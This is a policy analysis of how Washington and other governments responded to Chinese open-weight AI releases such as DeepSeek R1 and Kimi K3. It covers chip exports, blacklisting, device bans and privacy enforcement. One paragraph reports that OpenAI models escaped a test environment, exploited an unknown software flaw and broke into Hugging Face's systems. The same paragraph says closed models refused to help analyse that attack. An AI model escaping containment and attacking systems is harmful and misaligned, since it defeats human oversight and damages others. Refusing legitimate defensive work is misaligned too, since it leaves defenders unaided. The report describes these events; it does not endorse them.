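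The ban lasted three months. In July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal in which China would resume supplying magnets made from rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and that come mostly from China. David Sacks argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

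In April, the government's stated reason for the H20 ban was a supercomputer with possible military uses, and a payment to the Treasury does nothing to reduce that danger. Nothing new about the H20 or Chinese supercomputers came to light between April and July. But the ban was now doing more economic harm, because Beijing had restricted rare earths in April and car factories were running short of magnets. A government may reasonably give up a modest security benefit to reopen its factories. Officials who did so openly would not have needed Sacks's argument about Huawei, which was no stronger or weaker in July than in April.

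Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Washington had lifted the ban partly to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but judging by these sales, it did not achieve that.

### Stronger chips and the GAIN AI Act

In the autumn of 2025 some members of Congress tried to limit the president's freedom to allow AI chip sales to China. Moolenaar in the House and Senator Jim Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would require companies to certify that American customers had priority before exporting advanced AI chips to China. Supporters hoped to attach it to the defence act. Nvidia publicly opposed it, saying it solved a problem that did not exist. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported, citing two sources, that the "hotly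 contested" proposal would not be in the final text. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, confirmed that negotiators left it out.

The final text appeared on 7 December. The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, to approved customers in China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. He said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. On the same day federal prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. In January 2026 the Commerce Department put the new policy into a rule. Officials judge each H200 application separately, and Nvidia may send China no more than half as many H200s as it sells in the United States.

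Nobody in government presented the H200 decision as a response to R1. At most, officials drew from DeepSeek the argument that Chinese developers would advance with or without American chips. Company lobbying and the trade truce are both likelier causes. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the truce at the end of October, and as part of it Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies mostly owned by firms on the list. Another bill, from Representative Gregory Meeks, would ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries like China. Steptoe's tracker showed both this bill and the GAIN AI Act still at the first stage in August 2026.

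The defence act did include one restriction on dealings with China, a limit on American investment in Chinese AI and some other technologies, according to WilmerHale. The idea predates R1. Biden ordered similar limits in August 2023, and they took effect on 2 January 2025.

### The decision not to list DeepSeek

Reuters reported on 16 June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List the year before, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The Commerce Department had not published the listings. A State Department official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to obtain banned chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Reuters could not reach DeepSeek for comment, and no government body has published the evidence for the official's claims.

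The sources for the delay are anonymous, and only two of them support the claim that the committee gave its approval. Other evidence supports them. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the think tank CSIS, said the US had added nobody to the public Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Several people told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of a quarrel with Beijing. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, places the delay before a meeting between Trump and Xi. The Commerce Department did not directly answer questions about the gap and said it used many tools every day.

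The timing suggests that the US held off blacklisting DeepSeek because of trade talks. In March 2025, before the trade truce, the Commerce Department had added about 80 organisations to its trade blacklist, including a Beijing AI institute and subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) says officials reached a conclusion that politicians declined to ratify. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, welcomed the report as "a positive signal" in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

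Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List might have achieved little. The US government already barred American companies from selling it their best chips, and DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to copy. Zhipu AI offers a rough test, because Washington put it on the list in the week before R1 came out. Eighteen months later, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model in the world, until K3 replaced it. The listing did not prevent this, though Zhipu might have done better without it.

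One of Reuters's sources said American suppliers most need the list for lesser-known companies whose business they may not recognise. Dozens of the companies that officials identified had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and others had supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland. Until the government lists these companies, American exporters can sell to them in good faith.

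### Where the money came from

On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. They promised $100 billion at once and up to $500 billion over four years. R1 cannot have prompted the venture, because the companies had planned it for months and construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun the year before. R1 weakened the case for it, since investors concluded six days later that AI might need less computing power. The money was private, and Trump's contribution was to promise help with permits and electricity.

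On 8 April the House Science Committee's research subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) reports that four expert witnesses, from two think tanks, a policy institute and New York University, warned members not to dismiss China's gains as imitation. The witnesses had different politics and disagreed about export controls, but they agreed on the value of steady public investment in science and of reversing recent budget cuts. They testified while Congress was still paying attention.

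After R1, the administration's next budget request proposed cuts to federal science and technology that would have been the largest since the Second World War, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Congress largely rejected the cuts in January 2026, but preserving existing budgets is not a response to R1, and many legislators defend research funding every year because universities in their states depend on it.

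The federal spending that R1 is most likely to have prompted is a small grant. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation gave $75 million, and Nvidia a further $77 million, to the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle to build fully open models for scientists. The sponsors said the project would help keep America ahead in open AI, an argument that R1 had made much easier to make. But the foundation's money came from an existing programme for research infrastructure, where proposals usually take more than seven months to win approval, so the proposal may predate R1. Even if R1 prompted the whole $75 million, that sum is spread over five years, while the National Defense Education Act cost $183 million in 1959 alone, or about $2 billion in today's money.

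### The AI Action Plan

Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January 2025, before the panic over DeepSeek R1, and gave his advisers 180 days to write it. The law firm Mintz expected DeepSeek to put pressure on them to finish early. They published the plan on 23 July, 181 days after the order, so R1 did not speed it up.

R1 may have influenced the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The plan says the country needs "leading open models founded on American values" and that open models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world may adopt them as standards. It proposes to help start-ups and academics get access to computing power and to encourage small businesses to use open models, but it attached no new money to these proposals. Government tolerance of open models predated R1, since Biden's officials had advised against restricting them in July 2024. But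 DeepSeek's success did much to strengthen the idea that America was competing over whose open models the world would use.

Another passage required CAISI to test Chinese models, including for whether they repeat Communist Party positions, and to publish the results. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek ten weeks later. The Biden administration had created CAISI's predecessor in 2023 to test advanced models, but the standing order to test Chinese models and publish the findings was new, and R1 most likely prompted it.

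### The measures by origin

| Date | Measure | Origin | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Planned before R1 | Not enforced since May 2025, no replacement by June 2026 |
| 21 January 2025 | Stargate | Planned before R1 | Private project under construction |
| 24 January 2025 onwards | Agency and state device bans | New target, existing type of ban | In force |
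| 29 January 2025 | Decoupling bill (S. 321) | New bill, older aim | In committee, August 2026 |
| 7 February 2025 | No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | New target, existing type of ban | In committee, July 2026 |
| April 2025 | H20 licence requirement | Planned earlier, probably speeded up by R1 | Reversed July 2025 |
| 25 June 2025 | No Adversarial AI Act | New bill, existing type of ban | In committee, September 2026 |
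| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Planned before R1, parts probably shaped by it | Published |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI tests of DeepSeek | New | Published, later extended to other companies |
| 2025 | DeepSeek's Entity List nomination | New | Approved by the committee, unpublished in June 2026 |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales to China | Unrelated to R1 | Allowed under a rule of January 2026 |
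| 18 December 2025 | Defence act bans on DeepSeek | New target, existing type of ban | Law |
| 18 December 2025 | Defence act limits on investment in China | Planned before R1 | Law |

R1 had little influence on the most expensive and far-reaching measures in the table. Its clearest effects are CAISI's tests and the bans on using DeepSeek on official devices, which cost very little. The hypothesis that shocks revive existing proposals fits most rows, although "revive" is too strong for measures such as Stargate that were already going ahead.

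### Which responses were calibrated

The device bans were a good response. They were quick, and they protect official data, which was a real concern once people had read DeepSeek's privacy policy. They had almost no downside because civil servants had other chatbots. But most of the bans cover only one company. Moolenaar's bill of June 2025 addressed that problem, and Congress could have used it in December instead of leaving decisions about other Chinese developers to the defence secretary.

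Hawley's bill would have been an overreaction. It would have ended most joint research and investment with China to stop the spread of a model that anyone outside the United States could still download. Congress rarely passes anything on AI, which protects it from its worst ideas, but the same slowness delayed the device bans for eleven months. Congress responded to DeepSeek at once if the measure is the number of hearings, which Walgrave and colleagues counted.

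The response on chips is harder to judge because people disagree about whether the export controls are worth having. If they are, the government underreacted, and for longer than the Biden administration did over the H800. It left open gaps that it already knew about in January 2025. It restricted the H20, allowed it again three months later, and then allowed a much stronger chip. It dropped the rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using chips in third countries. Prosecutors pursued some smugglers, but the Commerce Department left dozens of suspected resellers off the list.

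An opponent of the controls would welcome the same record, apart from the prosecutions and the remaining ban on Blackwell chips. Sacks, whose position lies between the two, would sell China chips somewhat behind the best ones so that its developers keep using American technology. The policy is coherent but depends on Chinese companies buying the chips, and in 2025 their government told them not to buy the H20.

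The rare-earth dispute makes a calibrated response harder to identify, because Beijing could retaliate against any new restriction. That risk is a good reason for not listing DeepSeek, since listing it seemed likely to achieve little, but a weaker reason for not listing the rest of the 100-odd companies. A calibrated response could have been to list the resellers and drone suppliers, where a listing gives exporters information they lack, and hold back the DeepSeek listing to use in negotiations. Beijing might have objected to the other listings too, but it would have had to defend companies that few people had heard of.

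## What the US government did after Kimi K3

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, officials in Washington had had eighteen months to settle their view of Chinese open-weight models but had not done so. The Commerce Department was still holding back its listing of DeepSeek, and Congress's ban on DeepSeek in Pentagon systems was too narrow to cover Moonshot. Six days after the release, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that policymakers still had to decide whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, how tightly to control access to the best American ones, and how to get the rest of the world to use American AI. "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on," said Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

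### Four proposals from 2025

On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again working towards a de facto ban on Chinese models. Officials had considered four measures the year before:

- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber director's office would publish a warning about Chinese AI companies, which would put American firms off using their models.
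- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models. It had circulated draft rules inside the administration in the summer of 2025.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four proposals. Some of those officials had since lost influence. Axios reported in June that David Sacks was stepping back from daily work and that another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had just imposed export controls on Anthropic, was gaining influence. So the old proposals had fewer opponents in the administration when K3 was released.

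This is the clearest evidence from either episode that shocks revive old proposals, though it comes from anonymous sources, one of whom plainly disliked the measures. As Stan described, Reuters had reported the committee's approval of the DeepSeek listing a month before K3, which supports at least that part of the account.

The same source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. At that rate, officials would have heard roughly four to six such ideas between R1 and K3, so almost any Chinese release would have come soon after one of them.

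Other work had begun that spring. In April the science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale, but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued the abilities of distilled models might not hold up. The State Department began raising the copying with other governments, and PBS reported that Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a bill to punish it with sanctions. Also in April, two House committees opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models.

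### The argument over open models

Sacks, by now an outside adviser, attacked the revived proposals on 19 July. He wrote that the leading closed laboratories, which he called a duopoly by revenue, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Officials on the other side worried about hidden backdoors and weak security in Chinese models, but not all of them wanted a ban. One person familiar with the talks described a plan to publicise the dangers and encourage American open models instead. Another expected gradual pressure through procurement rules, threats of listing, and public criticism of companies that used Chinese AI.

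Within a week, the administration had found a position that both camps could accept, at least in public. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios defended ordinary distillation and open models but called large-scale covert copying unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that if Chinese companies crossed the line into theft, sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table".

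The distinction has the advantage of penalizing conduct rather than openness, which would spare American companies that publish their own weights. But it requires proof, and Kratsios had published no evidence for his accusation that Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's systems.

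Industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, which Nvidia hosts under the title *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that open weights let small companies, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep control of their own data, and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argued that because attackers will use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and run themselves. They asked the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers and for shared datasets and testing tools, and urged it to avoid "premature restrictions".

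The letter came four days after the reports of a ban, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that it did not mention China. That omission helped it attract support. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and by 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI's signature seems to conflict with Sacks's claim that the closed laboratories wanted open competition eliminated. But a company could sign a letter praising American open models and still hope that Washington would restrict Chinese ones.

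Most signatories had a commercial reason to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Nvidia gains from any model that needs chips, whoever made it, whereas closed labs sell access to models only they have. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and cheap open models threatened their margins, but OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because the developer cannot revoke or update weights after release. The signatories acknowledged that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The two sides disagree about whether this danger outweighs the benefit to defenders.

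That month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack shows little about openness because the models belonged to a closed company, although Axios called it a live test of Amodei's argument. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines. The signatories had described this kind of need three days before Axios's report, but one case cannot show how often defenders would have it.

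### Why a ban on downloadable weights is hard to enforce

Moonshot put K3's weights online on 27 July, a week after news of the possible ban (Feng 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A ban could still have made American use illegal, but it might have been almost impossible to enforce (Uko 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*).

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers sends nothing to China, so inspectors have no traffic to notice. Its engineers can retrain the model on their own data, rename it and build it into a product. A multinational can host the model through a foreign subsidiary. The law would also need to define a Chinese model. If an American company trains a small model on K3's answers, the new model contains none of K3's weights, and Congress would have to decide whether it counts as Chinese.

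K3's size makes it easier to police than most models. Even if each of its 2.8 trillion parameters is compressed to half a byte, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly five times the memory of one of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. Most American businesses would therefore rent K3 from hosting companies, which are few enough for a regulator to watch. The liability order that officials considered in 2025 would have worked through these companies, raising the cost of K3 for law-abiding businesses but doing nothing about hackers abroad.

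The Entity List is poorly suited to blocking American use of Chinese models, because it restricts exports to listed companies, not downloads from them. Americans can still download models from Zhipu, which is on the list, although Axios described a listing as effectively cutting off American access. A listing would work mainly by making companies worry about legal risk. The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers, the basis of the 2025 draft, are better suited to restricting what comes into the country.

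### August to November

In early August, the White House finished a framework for testing advanced AI that leaves out open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can volunteer closed models for government review before release, and nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that any limit on Chinese models was "still being negotiated separately". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the omission could help Chinese companies. A voluntary scheme could hardly have constrained Moonshot, which has no reason to seek Washington's approval.

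The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on 8 September. According to WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically extracting the abilities of American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

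Besides naming offenders, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, in a passage that CyberScoop quoted. The volume of copying isn't enough to establish this. The advisory cites billions of tokens, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so even ten billion would be less than a thousandth of the text used to train one model. The agencies may still be right, because a model can learn far more from a small amount of well-chosen reasoning by a stronger model than from the same amount of ordinary web text. The companies, but not the agencies, could test the claim by comparing models trained with and without the copied answers.

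The advisory resembles the one that officials shelved in 2025, but that draft would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models, whereas the new one mainly helps American developers defend their own. It is not binding. Developers were already adding safeguards. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes those that Anthropic introduced in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. Zhou wrote that, as of 15 October, the government had listed no company over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it.

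The administration issued its first binding measure on Monday 16 November, a set of rules on remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rules aimed to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models, according to KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Kratsios's accusation about chips in Thailand and a scandal at Nvidia that autumn, which drew attention to unpunished chip smuggling, may both have hastened the rules. The rules addressed a gap that the House had voted to close before R1.

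Two days later, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder idea, making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, in a story that The Jerusalem Post carried as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. This would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, which keep the data separate. A weakness of the plan is that a notice reading "uses Chinese AI" would not distinguish Airbnb from a company that sends its customers' messages to a server in China. Requiring companies to say where a model runs and what data it sees would give customers more information at about the same cost.

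Officials reportedly liked disclosure because it would avoid new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and spoke warmly of China.

### The House report

Hours after Trump came home, the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of their investigation. It had begun in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), so K3 did not prompt it. The committees had obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

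The full report, on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, makes five findings. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track. Companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price they want. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent. The risks are growing because the models are becoming more capable and may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

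To explain the urgency, the chairmen cited Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms manufacturers. A House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think the problem will be worse with AI models, because a renamed model inside a product is harder to find than a radio on a mast.

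The Huawei comparison supports acting early but exaggerates how much K3's users depend on China. A carrier with Huawei equipment needs the manufacturer's spare parts and updates, whereas a company with a copy of K3 can run it indefinitely, and Beijing could withhold only the next version. The chairmen have better evidence in the changing terms of access. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

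The committees' security evidence is stronger. K3 had done poorly at hacking in July, but in September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees concluded that Americans could no longer assume that Chinese models are "safely six months behind". Their example gives a lag of five months, which is close to existing estimates, so the more important change is that Chinese developers had nearly closed the much larger gap in hacking.

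The chairmen also cited a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning Chinese models at Airbnb would not have protected those banks. The break-ins are a reason to improve defences, and the recommendations mostly reflect that. They have five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. The sections on inventories and defences take up about eight of the eleven pages, and the section on punishing extraction takes up about one.

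That day the chairmen asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing power and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Their request overlaps with what Nvidia and its co-signatories asked for in July and returns to an aim of the AI Action Plan.

### What Washington proposed and what it adopted

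| Measure | When it originated | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designations of Chinese AI companies | 2025 | Threatened in July 2026, none over distillation by October |
| Security warning about Chinese models | 2025 | Shelved; agencies issued the distillation advisory in September 2026 |
| Liability for companies that host Chinese models | 2025 | Shelved, not issued |
| Supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | 2025 | Drafted and shelved, not issued |
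| Sanctions bill on model extraction | April 2026 | Proposed |
| Limits on remote access to American chips | Before R1 | Adopted 16 November 2026 |
| Disclosure of Chinese AI use | Reported November 2026 | Under discussion |
| Federal computing power and purchases for American open models | Older aim, requested again 20 November 2026 | Proposed |

Reuters reported in mid-November that US officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, even though Bessent had threatened sanctions in July. The four measures from 2025 failed to pass a second time. The remote-access rules are the only binding measure in the table, and they concern chips rather than models.

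### The two responses compared

The government published technical evidence much faster after K3 than after R1. CAISI published its tests of R1 253 days after DeepSeek released the model. CAISI and its British counterpart published their tests of K3 seven days after its release, before the weights were available for download. By then CAISI was working under the standing order that R1 had probably prompted, so the response to the first shock probably helped with the second. Officials debating a ban on cybersecurity grounds could read in the tests that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. The public record does not show whether this changed any of their minds.

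The evidence on copying had also improved since R1's release, when OpenAI voiced only a suspicion. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had published figures from its records, and OpenAI had told the House committee on China how DeepSeek employees evaded its restrictions, as Just Security recounted. The September advisory then gave details for six companies. This evidence supports a general pattern of copying, but much less of it bears on whether Moonshot built K3 by copying Fable.

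Officials proposed broad restrictions quickly after both releases. Hawley introduced his bill nine days after R1, and reports of a ban came four days after K3. After R1, officials also took small binding steps immediately, beginning with the Navy's ban on the fourth day. For the first four months after K3, they mostly issued threats and advice. Axios (2025) reported in April 2025 that the White House was considering action on DeepSeek among possible executive orders on AI. The White House was still considering the same kind of action more than a year later.

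Industry's position had changed most. When R1 came out, few American companies depended on a Chinese model, so a ban would have done them little harm. By October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, Airbnb and others had products that relied on Chinese models, and 235 companies had publicly supported open weights. The House chairmen are right that waiting makes restrictions more expensive, but a ban in early 2025 would have been a response to R1, which was poor at hacking.

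Given what officials knew in July 2026, declining to ban K3 was a sound decision, though they reached it more through disagreement among advisers and trade diplomacy than through analysis. Their failure to take simple steps is harder to excuse. Agencies could have replaced bans that name DeepSeek with a rule for any model that sends official data abroad or fails a hijacking test. The House chairmen were still requesting a durable rule of this kind in November. The hacking ability that officials had feared in K3 appeared two months later in a model from Zhipu, a company that had been on the Entity List since before R1.

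## How other governments responded to foreign model releases

DeepSeek's app spread around the world within days in late January 2025, so many governments had to decide what to do about it at about the same time. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes how regulators and ministries in more than twenty countries reacted. Their reactions are as close to a controlled comparison as salience shocks allow, because the app and the news were the same everywhere. The differences must therefore come from each country's laws, officials and interests.

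In Washington, the debate was mostly about whether China was catching up. Officials elsewhere mostly asked what happened to the text that people typed into the DeepSeek app, a question unrelated to R1's capabilities. DeepSeek's December 2024 privacy policy already disclosed that the company stored users' data in China, but few people outside China used the app then, so regulators had little reason to read it. The publicity brought millions of new users, which increased both the privacy risk and the attention to it.

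### The app, the rented copy and the downloaded weights

Where the data goes depends on who runs the model. When people use DeepSeek's own app or website, their text goes to the company's servers, and Chinese authorities can demand it under Chinese law. Because R1's weights are public, a cloud company in another country can also run the model on its own machines and rent out access, in which case the data goes to that company. An organisation with enough hardware can run the model itself and keep its data on its own systems.

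Other risks come from the model itself, so they remain wherever it runs. A local copy of a DeepSeek model still repeats Communist Party claims, and an agent built on it is still easy to hijack. Banning the app therefore protects confidential data but doesn't address the model's behaviour, while banning local copies addresses the behaviour but doesn't protect data entered into the app.

Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy either. CSIRT-MU, the security team of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, advises in its *Warning* that even a local model can send requests over the internet unless administrators block them. These requests come from the software that runs the model, not from the weights, and blocking that software's outside connections is an easy precaution.

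### Italy banned the service and South Korea negotiated

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, the day after the market fall. It asked what personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China, according to its press release, *IA* (2025). DeepSeek had 20 days to reply, according to the law firm Hunton. It replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that European data protection law did not apply to it.

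On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national regulator limit or forbid the processing of personal data. The Garante found that registered users could still log in through the website, so DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and the GDPR applied. It also found that the company had published its privacy policy only in English, had not given a legal basis for each use of the data, and had not appointed a representative in the EU.

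The Garante had good reason to ban DeepSeek only two days after questioning it. DeepSeek had denied that the regulator had any authority over it, so the two could hardly have spent the other 18 days negotiating. The Garante had also treated an American company in much the same way in March 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over similar failings. It lifted that ban within weeks, after OpenAI made changes. DeepSeek made some changes too, but its ban was still in force a year later.

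South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and on 15 February it withdrew its app from Korean app stores on the commission's recommendation (Fortune, 2025). Existing users could keep using it. The commission explained that a full ban "could be controversial before its liability is officially determined" (Korea Daily, *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*).

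The commission published its findings on 24 April. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had sent user data without consent to three companies in China and one in the United States. One of them, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, received the text of users' prompts. According to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, a commission official accepted that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but said that DeepSeek had neither told its users nor asked their permission.

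The commission multiplied about 50,000 daily users by the days in a month to estimate that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million people. This method counts each person who used the app every day about thirty times, so the real number was probably much smaller.

By then DeepSeek had fixed much of what the commission complained about. It had let users keep their prompts out of AI training, written a privacy policy in Korean, introduced age checks and stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance affiliate. The commission also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already transferred. Downloads resumed on 28 April, although the company had only partly accepted the recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission planned to inspect DeepSeek at least twice a year. The inquiry took twelve weeks, compared with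 five months for the commission's earlier joint inquiry into OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

DeepSeek fixed specific faults in its service for Korean users. Christakis and Raj point out that in January 2026 its privacy policy for Europeans still offered no clear way to opt out of AI training. They suggest that DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea because the commission had a record of severe penalties, including an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and because the market may have mattered more to the company than any single European one.

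A Greek case suggests that the scope of a regulator's demands also matters. On 21 May 2025 Greece's regulator ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, and the company did so a week later. Greece applied the same regulation as Italy and is a much smaller market, so neither stricter law nor commercial weight explains why DeepSeek complied. The Greek order required one specific thing that DeepSeek could do in a week, whereas the Garante had raised nearly every aspect of how the company handled data. By May, though, DeepSeek had also had four months to learn that European regulators would persist.

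German regulators tried a more inventive method, with less success. In May, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app in Germany or comply with the law. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as "illegal content" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but the companies left it in their stores. Christakis, a law professor, thinks part of her legal argument was mistaken. She relied on the GDPR's rules about transferring data out of the EU, but European guidelines do not count it as a transfer when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. The GDPR's other duties, such as keeping data secure, would still apply.

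### Bans on official systems

Governments could also protect their own secrets by giving orders to their staff, which required no cooperation from DeepSeek. On 4 February 2025, eight days after the market fall, Australia's Home Affairs secretary, Stephanie Foster, ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from all their systems. She cited the company's "extensive collection of data" and the danger that a foreign government could demand it, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*.

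The secretary could act this fast because Australia's protective security framework already let her issue directions that agencies must follow. The DeepSeek order followed a similar one that restricted TikTok in April 2023, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. The US Congress had to pass a law for its own ban, which took far longer.

The Australian news site Capital Brief's *Australia's DeepSeek ban 'challenging to enforce' due to open source code* objected that the ban is harder to police than the one on TikTok because officials can still download the weights. That matters only if the government wanted to keep officials away from the model itself. Foster's stated concern was the exposure of data to China, which a properly isolated local copy does not cause. The Victorian state government's *Administrative Guideline* makes this distinction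 explicit by exempting open-source models that agencies run on a government system with suitable safeguards.

Some critics thought Foster had done too little. In an article on the website of opposition senator Paterson, Alastair MacGibbon of the security company CyberCX called on the government to extend the ban to operators of critical infrastructure and to advise other businesses. CyberCX would probably gain from such advice, but power and water companies hold information that a foreign intelligence service would want.

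Australian governments then replaced the rule about one company with rules about a type of risk. Queensland moved fastest. It adopted a DeepSeek policy in February 2025 and replaced it the same month with a general policy on restricted applications, according to the Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy (Repealed)* (2025). The federal government did not issue a general technology standard until 22 October. The standard has a "Deny List" of products that agencies must remove, according to Cyber Daily. The government also told agencies to use only generative AI products that run on certified hosting providers, as the law firm Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* explains. This requirement concerns where the data goes and applies whichever company made the model.

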